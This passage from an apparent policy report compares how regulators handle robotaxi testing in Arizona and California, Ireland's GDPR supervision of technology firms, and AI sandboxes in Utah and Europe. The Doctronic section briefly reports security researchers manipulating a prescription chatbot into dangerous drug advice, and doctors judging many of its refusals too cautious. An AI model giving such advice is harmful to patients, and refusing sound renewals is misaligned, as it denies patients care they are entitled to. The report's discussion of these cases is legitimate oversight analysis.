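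Testing with nobody inside requires a separate permit with stricter conditions, including continuous remote monitoring. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge fares. It approved an updated filing from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in August 2026 (CPUC (2026)).

Arizona's leniency may have contributed to Herzberg's death, but nobody can show that California's rules would have prevented it. Those rules would have required Uber to train the driver and required her to monitor the car, but Uber had already given her weeks of training and had a rule against phones. A permit application might have exposed Uber's lack of a safety plan, but only if officials had asked about one. The NTSB wanted states to require more than California did, including a specific plan for inattentive drivers,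 and it acknowledged that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules made tests safer.

Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, where Pennsylvania had no guidance at the time. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash, and the way Uber ran its tests, significantly influenced the guidance they published four months later. Under it, companies that want to test above 25 mph must now use two people or give a single driver extra training. Applying for a permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had done so by late 2019, partly because a permit served as a stamp of approval, as admission to Britain's fintech sandbox did. Officials sent all six applications back for more information.

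### Cruise loses its permits

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise and the DMV disputed whether the company had shown officials the video of the dragging.

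The case shows how much officials rely on companies for information. A collision report did not help them if it left out the worst part of the collision. But a company could lose its permits for giving an incomplete account, so Cruise and its rivals had a strong reason to be candid. By 2026 Cruise had lost both permits, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

Arizona could also stop a company's tests after a fatal crash. Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey told the transportation department to suspend Uber's. But because the state had asked for so little information beforehand, it had little chance of finding a problem before someone was hurt.

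### Did the stricter state lose the industry?

Arizona allowed cars with nobody inside from 2015, while California adopted rules for them in 2018 and had issued a single permit for such tests by January 2019. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix before expanding to other cities, as CBS News noted in late 2025.

By then, however, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Companies with test permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's roads in the year to November 2025, nearly half of those miles without a driver. Arizona's orders did not require companies to report mileage, so an exact comparison is difficult, but California clearly has a large industry. Waymo now operates in 13 areas of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), including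 some in states with very different rules.

The number of companies with a California permit to test with a driver has fallen to 36 from a peak of 58, by the Assembly's count. The NTSB counted 62 in 2019, so the fall may be larger. Some of these companies left the business, as Uber did when it sold its self-driving unit to another developer, so the fall alone does not show an exodus to other states.

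California did fall behind in driverless trucks, which its rules prohibited until April 2026. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the lack of such trucks partly to opposition from trade unions. Aurora, a truck developer based in Silicon Valley, tested in Texas instead and welcomed California's rule change, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The ban on trucks moved tests elsewhere, but the permit system for cars seems to have deterred few companies for long.

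Uber's move also brought Arizona little lasting benefit. The company kept its self-driving headquarters in Pittsburgh, and most of its staff in Tempe were test drivers. It closed the Tempe operation in May 2018, about 17 months after the trucks arrived.

Weather explains little of the difference between the two states, since both have mild weather and good roads, as Smart Cities Dive pointed out in 2018. Those conditions do help explain why companies preferred them to snowier places. Talent and customers probably matter more. Waymo and Aurora developed near Silicon Valley's engineers, and San Francisco and Los Angeles offer millions of potential passengers. A company that wants to sell rides there has to accept California's terms, even if it prefers Arizona's. A smaller state with the same rules might have lost more testing.

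### What each state changed

Arizona responded to the crash by punishing only Uber, and other companies could still test as Uber had. In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of an Institute of Automated Mobility, led by representatives of commerce, transport and universities, to do research and recommend policy. A year later the NTSB urged Arizona to require companies to submit a risk management plan before testing, and to have experts review the plan. A spokesman for Ducey said the state would review the recommendations, according to AZPM.

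Instead, in 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law. In *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*, the Arizona Department of Transportation tells companies to follow existing laws and policies, and doesn't mention expert review. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists no separate closing date for either recommendation to Arizona. The state may have learned something through its institute, but its rules for companies show little sign of it.

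Arizona's defenders can cite *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026), published in October. This finding is evidence against the idea that light rules must produce dangerous roads. But Phoenix's streets may simply be easier to drive on, and a mature commercial service poses different risks from the prototypes that Uber was testing. Waymo also has to satisfy California's officials, so Phoenix may benefit from supervision that Arizona does not fund.

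California's new rules of April 2026 tighten some requirements while opening the roads to heavy self-driving trucks. Emergency officials can order robotaxis to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and police can cite the companies for traffic violations. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set standards for the staff who assist cars remotely and widen the data that companies must report. The industry's association said the state offered "a clear, workable path", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The state seems to have learned from experience, because the changes deal with problems that arise only once driverless cars are working in real cities. But the process was slow, and the DMV published its first draft in April 2025, a year and a half after it suspended Cruise.

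In November 2026 the DMV used its permits more narrowly, barring Waymo's driverless freeway service but letting the company carry passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May because its cars kept driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. It later resumed the rides. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and required Waymo to prove that its cars respond reliably to construction zones and emergency vehicles before resuming it.

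The order applies only in California, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This gave Arizona drivers a precaution that their state had not ordered.

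## Ireland: one host supervising technology companies for all of Europe

California's order protected Arizona's drivers only because Waymo chose to apply it everywhere. European privacy law gives companies less choice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, one national authority leads supervision of how a company handles personal data across the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. For Meta, Google, TikTok, Microsoft, LinkedIn, X and OpenAI, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

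### Headquarters and the lead supervisor

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead authority for a company is the one in the country of its main European establishment, normally its headquarters. This spares companies from answering to about 30 authorities that might contradict one another.

The European Data Protection Board can overrule the lead authority. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* describes the procedure. When the DPC has investigated a service that people use in several countries, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and they can object. The DPC can then revise the draft, as it did in 2025 when another authority objected to its findings on a user's request to Microsoft for personal data. If it declines to revise the draft, it must refer the dispute to the Board, where the national authorities sit together and can issue a binding decision.

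Ireland attracted technology companies' European headquarters with a 12.5 per cent tax rate on company profits, English-speaking staff and access to the European market, not a promise of lenient privacy enforcement. Google and Facebook had both set up in Dublin about a decade before the GDPR applied, so a policy about tax and jobs determined which country's regulator would enforce it against them.

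The result resembles the worked example in which a host gains by being lax. Ireland receives the jobs and tax revenue, while about 99 per cent of the Europeans whose data the companies hold live elsewhere.

### When the Board overruled Ireland

Other authorities soon complained that Ireland was slow. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, told the European Parliament in 2021 that Germany had sent Ireland more than 50 complaints about WhatsApp and that Ireland had closed none of them. That May the Parliament voted by 541 to 1, with 151 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly, but the Commission did not do so.

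The Board's decisions are better evidence than the complaints, because they show what Ireland proposed and what its peers thought the same facts deserved.

| Case | Fine Ireland proposed | Fine after the Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, data used for targeted advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
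| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | none | €1.2 billion |

Eight authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, according to Allen & Overy's *Irish DPC issues a EUR 225 million fine against WhatsApp*. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021) explains that the Board disagreed with some of Ireland's findings as well as the size of the fine, and gave WhatsApp less time to comply. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* attributes the increase in the fine to a "clear instruction" from the Board. The earlier Twitter fine took months to settle and passed only by majority vote, according to Decision Marketing's *Irish up WhatsApp fine 350% to €225m after EDPB call*.

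In the Facebook case, the change to the findings mattered more than the fine. Ireland had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. The Board rejected this, which put the legal basis of Meta's main business in doubt across Europe.

The Board also told Ireland to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order new investigations. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 29 January 2025. The DPC had a serious legal point about who may direct an independent authority, but winning would have reduced its duty to investigate Ireland's largest companies.

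In these four cases, Ireland imposed over €1.5 billion more in fines than it had proposed, which is more than a third of the €4.04 billion it had imposed by the end of 2025. The cases are not a fair sample of Ireland's work, because the Board rules only when authorities disagree. But the Board raised the fine in all four, much as federal examiners tended to correct the ratings that American states gave their own banks.

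### Slow with hospitals too

The DPC has a poor record on speed. In 2018 a user asked Meta for data in its internal databases, and Meta refused. The DPC did not issue a preliminary draft decision on the resulting complaint until October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court two months later. In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases and concluded 11,734. It says that many complainants now use AI, which makes their documents longer and more complicated.

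The DPC has been no quicker with organisations that could not leave Ireland. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but the draft decision did not follow until December 2025. A Dublin education board reported a data breach in November 2018 and was fined €125,000 in June 2025. These delays suggest a shortage of staff or poor procedures more than favours to foreign companies.

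Big cases are slow outside Ireland too. Luxembourg's authority took three years to fine Amazon €746 million, and a court upheld the fine almost four years later, in March 2025. But Luxembourg also tries to attract company headquarters, so it is a weaker comparison than the Irish hospital.

Much of the delay now comes after the decision. Irish fines become payable only when a court confirms them, and companies with hundreds of millions at stake usually appeal. The DPC had levied about €4.5 billion by September 2026 but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In November 2024, LinkedIn appealed a €310 million fine, and a year later the High Court was still hearing arguments about what kind of appeal the law allows and whether companies can introduce new evidence.

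TikTok's case shows how much a company can gain from the delay. In April 2025 the DPC fined it €530 million for letting staff in China access Europeans' data, and ordered it to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok told the High Court that compliance would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and the court put the orders on hold. In June 2026 the court upheld the fine but told the DPC to reconsider the ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*).

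The DPC opposed TikTok in court, and in a separate case it persuaded the Court of Appeal to overturn a delay that Meta had won. A captured regulator would be unlikely to fight these cases, but the DPC's efforts did not help any user whose data went to China in the meantime.

### The largest fines in Europe

Ireland's defenders point to the size of its fines. Ireland imposed €530.8 million of the fines that authorities across Europe issued in 2025, which totaled €1.15 billion according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. Denmark imposed €13,300 and Sweden €23,350, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report Recent Trends*. John Magee, a lawyer commenting on an annual survey of fines in Irish Tech News, called Ireland's Data Protection Commission "Europe's pre-eminent enforcer by some distance".

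These totals mostly reflect where the companies are based. GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, so a fairly lenient supervisor of Meta and TikTok would still impose more in fines than a strict supervisor of Danish shops. The fines also prove little about how strict Ireland itself wanted to be before 2024, since it had not wanted to impose the largest one, Meta's €1.2 billion.

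Recent decisions reflect better on Ireland. Other regulators accepted its €530 million TikTok decision without a ruling from the Board. In 2024 Ireland imposed €652 million in fines across 11 decisions, mostly on LinkedIn and Meta (Irish Legal News, *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year*, 2025). The DPC most likely learned from repeated defeats what its peers would accept, so its regulatory learning came from other regulators rather than from the companies it hosts.

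The DPC's budget also rose, from about €12 million in 2018 to €29.1 million in 2025, when it had 295 staff. For 2026 it asked for an increase of more than €10 million, to €39.8 million, and received an increase of about €3 million. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) quotes letters released under freedom of information law, in which the DPC complained that the public spending department had made it pause recruitment for several weeks. The DPC also pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for a single law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act.

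The DPC based its request for more money partly on Ireland's role as a hub, writing that the regulator's international reputation supported "confidence in Ireland's regulatory environment". Strict supervision can serve a hub strategy if a government believes this, but Irish ministers gave the DPC less than a third of the increase it wanted, citing wider pressure on the budget.

### The commissioner from Meta

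In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as the DPC's third commissioner, for a five-year term. Sweeney worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021 and was head of public policy for Facebook and later WhatsApp, according to The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*. PYMNTS (2025) reported that more than 40 civil society groups wrote to the EU's justice commissioner to express "extreme concern".

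The critics objected to the selection process as well as the appointee. Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reports that a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies sat on the interview panel, and that a rival candidate lodged an official complaint about it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties then complained to the European Commission, arguing that EU law requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality".

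Ireland's Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, which it had made through the state's Public Appointments Service (Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). This defends the procedure but does not fully answer the complaint, because people can still doubt the impartiality of a commissioner chosen through a fair competition. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner behind several of the complaints that led to Meta's fines, called the appointment "mind-blowing" at a privacy conference in Washington in 2026, and Sweeney answered her critics there the next day, according to IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*.

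A regulator needs people who know how the companies work, and Sweeney is one of three commissioners. Sweeney taking part in Meta's cases would be better evidence of capture than the appointment itself, as would Ireland's draft decisions on Meta again falling short of what other authorities want.

The dispute exposed a gap in the European safeguards. The Board can overrule Ireland's decisions, but nobody outside Ireland can easily overturn its choice of regulators. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments, RTÉ reported.

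### Training AI on Europeans' posts

In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, after the DPC asked it to wait. Meta submitted new documents in February 2025. After further talks, it gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, and added filters to remove personal details from the data. Training began that May. The DPC required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, but it has not approved the training or found it lawful.

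In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta. This is some evidence that Ireland was not unusually lenient, although the court made only a preliminary assessment.

X began using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models in May 2024. That August, the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used that power. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August, and the DPC dropped the case when X made the promise permanent. The DPC could act quickly partly because X's European company is in Dublin, under the jurisdiction of the Irish courts. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of the year.

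The DPC also asked the Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board issued in December 2024. Ireland could then apply principles its peers had already agreed on, instead of hearing their objections afterwards.

Most of the Data Protection Commission's AI work never becomes a formal case. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies voluntarily show the DPC their products before launch. Unlike the FCA's sandbox, it does not relax any rules, and the DPC can open an inquiry if talks fail. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated the inner workings of ChatGPT Agent, which can book a table or compare flights, and made its warnings to users clearer before the European launch in July 2025. LinkedIn reduced the range of data it would use for training and added protections for users under 18. The DPC expects more cases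 about AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

The DPC's most striking result has since come from its work on the agents. In November 2026 X stopped training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, and had now promised not to. The DPC wrote in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that such training breaks the GDPR.

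Within weeks of raising the matter, one supervisor obtained commitments that protect people in 30 countries. That is much more useful than a fine seven years later, especially since a company cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so nobody else can check whether the companies keep them.

### Overruling the host, or replacing it

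The Board has made Ireland's supervision stricter, but it usually has to wait for Ireland's draft decision before it can rule. A lead authority can therefore avoid being overruled for years by not finishing a draft. In 2023, though, Norway used an emergency procedure to ban Meta's personalised advertising at home and persuade the Board to order Ireland to extend the ban to the rest of Europe. From 2027, a new EU law will set deadlines for cross-border cases, generally 12 to 15 months.

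National authorities can sometimes act without the lead authority. A separate privacy law covers access to information stored on a person's device, and each country enforces it independently. This may explain how Italy could fine Meta's Irish company €805 million in November 2026 over access to private photos on users' phones. The fine is listed in *805 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Meta Platforms Ireland* (Holzhofer, 2026).

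The EU supervises the most capable AI models centrally rather than through a host country. Its AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that make general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and, since August 2026, seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other duties, some of which the EU has postponed. A frontier lab with its European headquarters in Dublin therefore has the same supervisor for its models as one based in Paris, although Ireland would still lead on supervising its use of personal data.

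Supervision by the Commission's AI Office removes the incentive that worried Ireland's critics, because no single country's jobs depend on the office's decisions. But when Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers, other authorities could object and take the matter to the Board, and they have no similar power over the Commission.

The Commission also wants to attract AI companies. The AI Office is part of a department that both promotes and polices European AI. That department reports to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner whom Austria asked to consider hosting Anthropic. If the EU took up Austria's proposal, Virkkunen's officials would be trying to attract Anthropic while supervising its models, and only the EU's courts could overrule them.

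## AI sandboxes in Utah, the European Union and Britain

Ireland's privacy regulator examines AI products before launch without relaxing any rules. Utah goes further and will suspend a state rule for a single company to test whether the rule still makes sense. Financial regulators learned most from talking to firms and only occasionally needed to suspend a rule. A government has learned something useful from an AI sandbox if the sandbox led to a change in a law, a regulation or a supervisor's working methods.

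### Utah's AI office

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. The office chooses subjects to study, recommends laws and must report to legislators every year. It can also sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which adjusts or suspends a state rule for one company's product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the regulator responsible for the field must sign too. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule for everyone.

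The office's objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation. When the office opened, the Utah Department of Commerce said the state was home to many AI companies and wanted to encourage the industry. A summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board lists four staff at the office.

### Mental-health chatbots

The office first studied mental health. It surveyed licensed professionals and held panels and focus groups, and about 5 per cent of the state's therapists reported that AI had harmed a client. In its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report*, the office proposed to legislators that chatbot companies should not sell users' conversations and should disclose what their products can and cannot do. It said therapists should be free to use AI but remain responsible for their patients' care. It also proposed some legal protection for developers who followed good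 clinical practice, kept humans involved until a product had proved safe and paid for outside audits.

The office also signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, a Utah company. Schools can offer its app to teenagers. If the app holds a conversation that only a licensed therapist may have, the company gets 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The app must refer high-risk cases to a trusted adult, and parents must consent to its use.

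In March 2025 Utah enacted *H.B. 452*, which follows much of the office's advice. Mental-health chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' data. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The law also gives companies a defence against accusations of practising therapy without a licence. To use it, a company must document how it built the chatbot and file a safety policy with the state, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025).

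The office's work therefore led to a new law, but its sandbox probably contributed little. ElizaChat signed its sandbox agreement on 2 December 2024, after the office had written its proposals and less than four months before the law passed. The office's *ElizaChat* page describes the safeguards but gives no results. The office learned most from its survey and panels, which required no leniency towards anyone. In the same year that Utah passed its law, Nevada banned AI systems from providing mental-health care at all, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah's study may have persuaded its legislators to regulate the chatbots rather than ban them, although a state that wanted to encourage AI companies might have preferred regulation anyway.

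### An AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced a riskier experiment in which Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The law reserves that job for licensed professionals.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and decides whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

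Under the office's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic (2026), a doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check every renewal afterwards, and from then on they would review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement leaves privacy law and patients' right to sue intact. Doctronic must report monthly on complaints, harm and how often doctors disagree with the system, and the office can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason.

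Doctronic published its first five months of results in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises them. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time. Doctors thought 31 per cent of the system's refusals were too cautious.

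These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the sample was small, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and the test was generous, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. In the remaining 3 per cent of cases, neither doctor was satisfied with what the system had gathered. Once doctors review only a sample, most such renewals would go straight to a pharmacy. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which would make it more useful but could also let more mistakes through. The office has commissioned an independent evaluation.

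After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into giving dangerous advice about drugs, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard said that the flaws persisted after it alerted Doctronic in January. It tested the public chatbot rather than the version in the pilot, which blocks controlled substances. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but that conclusion does not cover atypical users, such as people seeking drugs they should not have.

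### The doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share results with the board. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect.

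The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still checking every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also suggested that the board had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing its letter outside an open meeting. The American College of Physicians also objected, mainly to the later phases, in which the system would act before a doctor had reviewed the renewal.

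Two weeks later the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed substantial changes to the pilot. The office had found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for the pilot's renewals. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, it also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal.

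Critics wanted the office to make Doctronic obtain patients' full medical records, but it refused. It conceded that such records matter most for chronic conditions, which the pilot covers. But about 22 per cent of Utah's adults have no regular primary-care provider, by one estimate, and a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot was supposed to help. Doctronic must instead encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and note their reasons if they decline.

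The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital from the list. It also corrected a flaw in the original plan, which would have let Doctronic move to lighter checks after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so a good record with common drugs might have led to automatic renewals of rarer ones. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately. The office bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against malpractice by the AI system or cover the cost themselves. It also discusses new proposals with a working group from the medical board.

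The state would probably not have made these improvements in supervision so soon without the pilot. But most of them came from clinicians' criticism and a careful reading of the contract, and the state could have had both before the first patient used the system. The pilot has not yet changed the law on who may prescribe. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the office listed possible permanent rules, including an AI licence modelled on a doctor's training.

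### What Utah gains by going first

Doctronic picked Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare, and the company has since talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have similar schemes. Utah told its medical board that it did not promote any private company, but its Department of Commerce had announced the pilot as a "groundbreaking partnership" with Doctronic.

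Utah can suspend its own laws to compete for AI companies, but not federal ones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends on federal restraint, which a later administration could end. The courts have not settled who is liable for an AI system's prescribing errors, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

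Utah has kept expanding the scheme. Legion Health's pilot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, and in October 2026 Nolla Health announced that its system could issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

| Pilot | Doctors check before the prescription goes out | Doctors check every prescription afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
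| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples and incidents |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |

Legion must reach more than 98 per cent agreement with doctors to leave its first stage and 99 per cent to leave the next, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's original proposal listed what it would measure but set no pass marks. The difference is another sign that the office's supervision has become stricter.

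The move to first prescriptions is harder to justify on the evidence. In July 2026 doctors were still checking every Doctronic renewal. Starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one, because the system must assess a new complaint that no doctor has yet diagnosed. Nolla's system is tightly limited to approved treatments for mild or moderate acne in adults. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first. The office had about 40 more proposals to consider when it met the medical board. The office has started to use outside evaluators, which should help, because it is too small to supervise dozens of experiments closely.

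### Europe's sandboxes waive fines

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. These makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Article 57 requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries.

A European sandbox relaxes the rules much less than Utah's does. A company agrees a plan with the national authority and develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as the GDPR, if the regulator responsible for them took part and gave guidance. Companies may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain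 systems in the public interest and under strict conditions. They remain liable for any damage they cause to others, and the authority can stop a test that becomes too dangerous.

At the end of a company's time in the sandbox, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. Other regulators must view the report favourably when they assess the product, so it could become a stamp of approval like admission to the FCA's sandbox. The public sees it only if both the company and the authority agree. But the authority must publish an annual report, or at least a summary, covering incidents, lessons and any recommended changes to the Act. Utah publishes its agreements in full, so outsiders can learn more about what a particular company may do, but Europe's annual reports are better suited to changing the law.

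Most countries have little to report so far. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved the deadline for opening a sandbox from August 2026 to August 2027.

### Delaying the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

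The European Commission, which proposed the amendment in November 2025, argued that companies could not sensibly comply yet. The technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into engineering requirements were late, and many countries had not appointed enforcement authorities. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for European companies. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy and overlapping rules were holding back Europe's technology firms.

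More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital amendments, which they saw as deregulation presented as simplification. Delay leaves people without protection while companies use AI to judge their job applications or creditworthiness. It also penalises firms that spent money to comply early, and others may learn that lobbying for more time works.

The critics are right that the delay has a downside, but the missing standards were a real problem, and enforcing unclear duties might have produced paperwork without much safety. The competitiveness argument for delay is more worrying because it would still apply once the standards were ready. If Europe postponed its rules again at that point, that would be good evidence that it was weakening them to keep companies.

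The delay could help regulators learn from the sandboxes. Under the original timetable, countries had to open them on the same day that most high-risk duties began. They now have four months between the two dates, although companies have less reason to seek protection from fines under duties that do not yet apply. The Commission justified the delay by citing missing standards and authorities, not sandbox findings.

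### Norway and Spain

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened an AI sandbox well before the AI Act existed. It gave selected projects free advice for a few months and published its conclusions, but did not exempt them from the law.

One of the first participants was NAV, Norway's national welfare agency. NAV wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work, to avoid unnecessary meetings with them and their employers. The sandbox concluded that the law probably allowed NAV to use such a prediction to support its staff's decisions. It was much less clear that NAV could train the model on the records of large numbers of former patients, who would gain nothing from it. The project exposed a gap in the law that only legislators could close. It also clarified the regulator's reading of the law for other public bodies, which is a modest change in supervisory practice.

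In 2025 Spain chose 12 high-risk AI systems, in fields such as employment and biometric identification, and had their makers try to meet AI Act duties that did not yet apply. That December its AI supervision agency, AESIA, published 16 guides based on the work, covering topics such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping.

The guides, which Spain developed without suspending any rules, are the clearest product of any finished AI sandbox in Europe. They are not binding, and they cover how to follow the rules, not whether the rules are good. But they give Spanish inspectors and companies a shared idea of what compliance looks like, which neither had before.

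### Britain's AI Growth Lab

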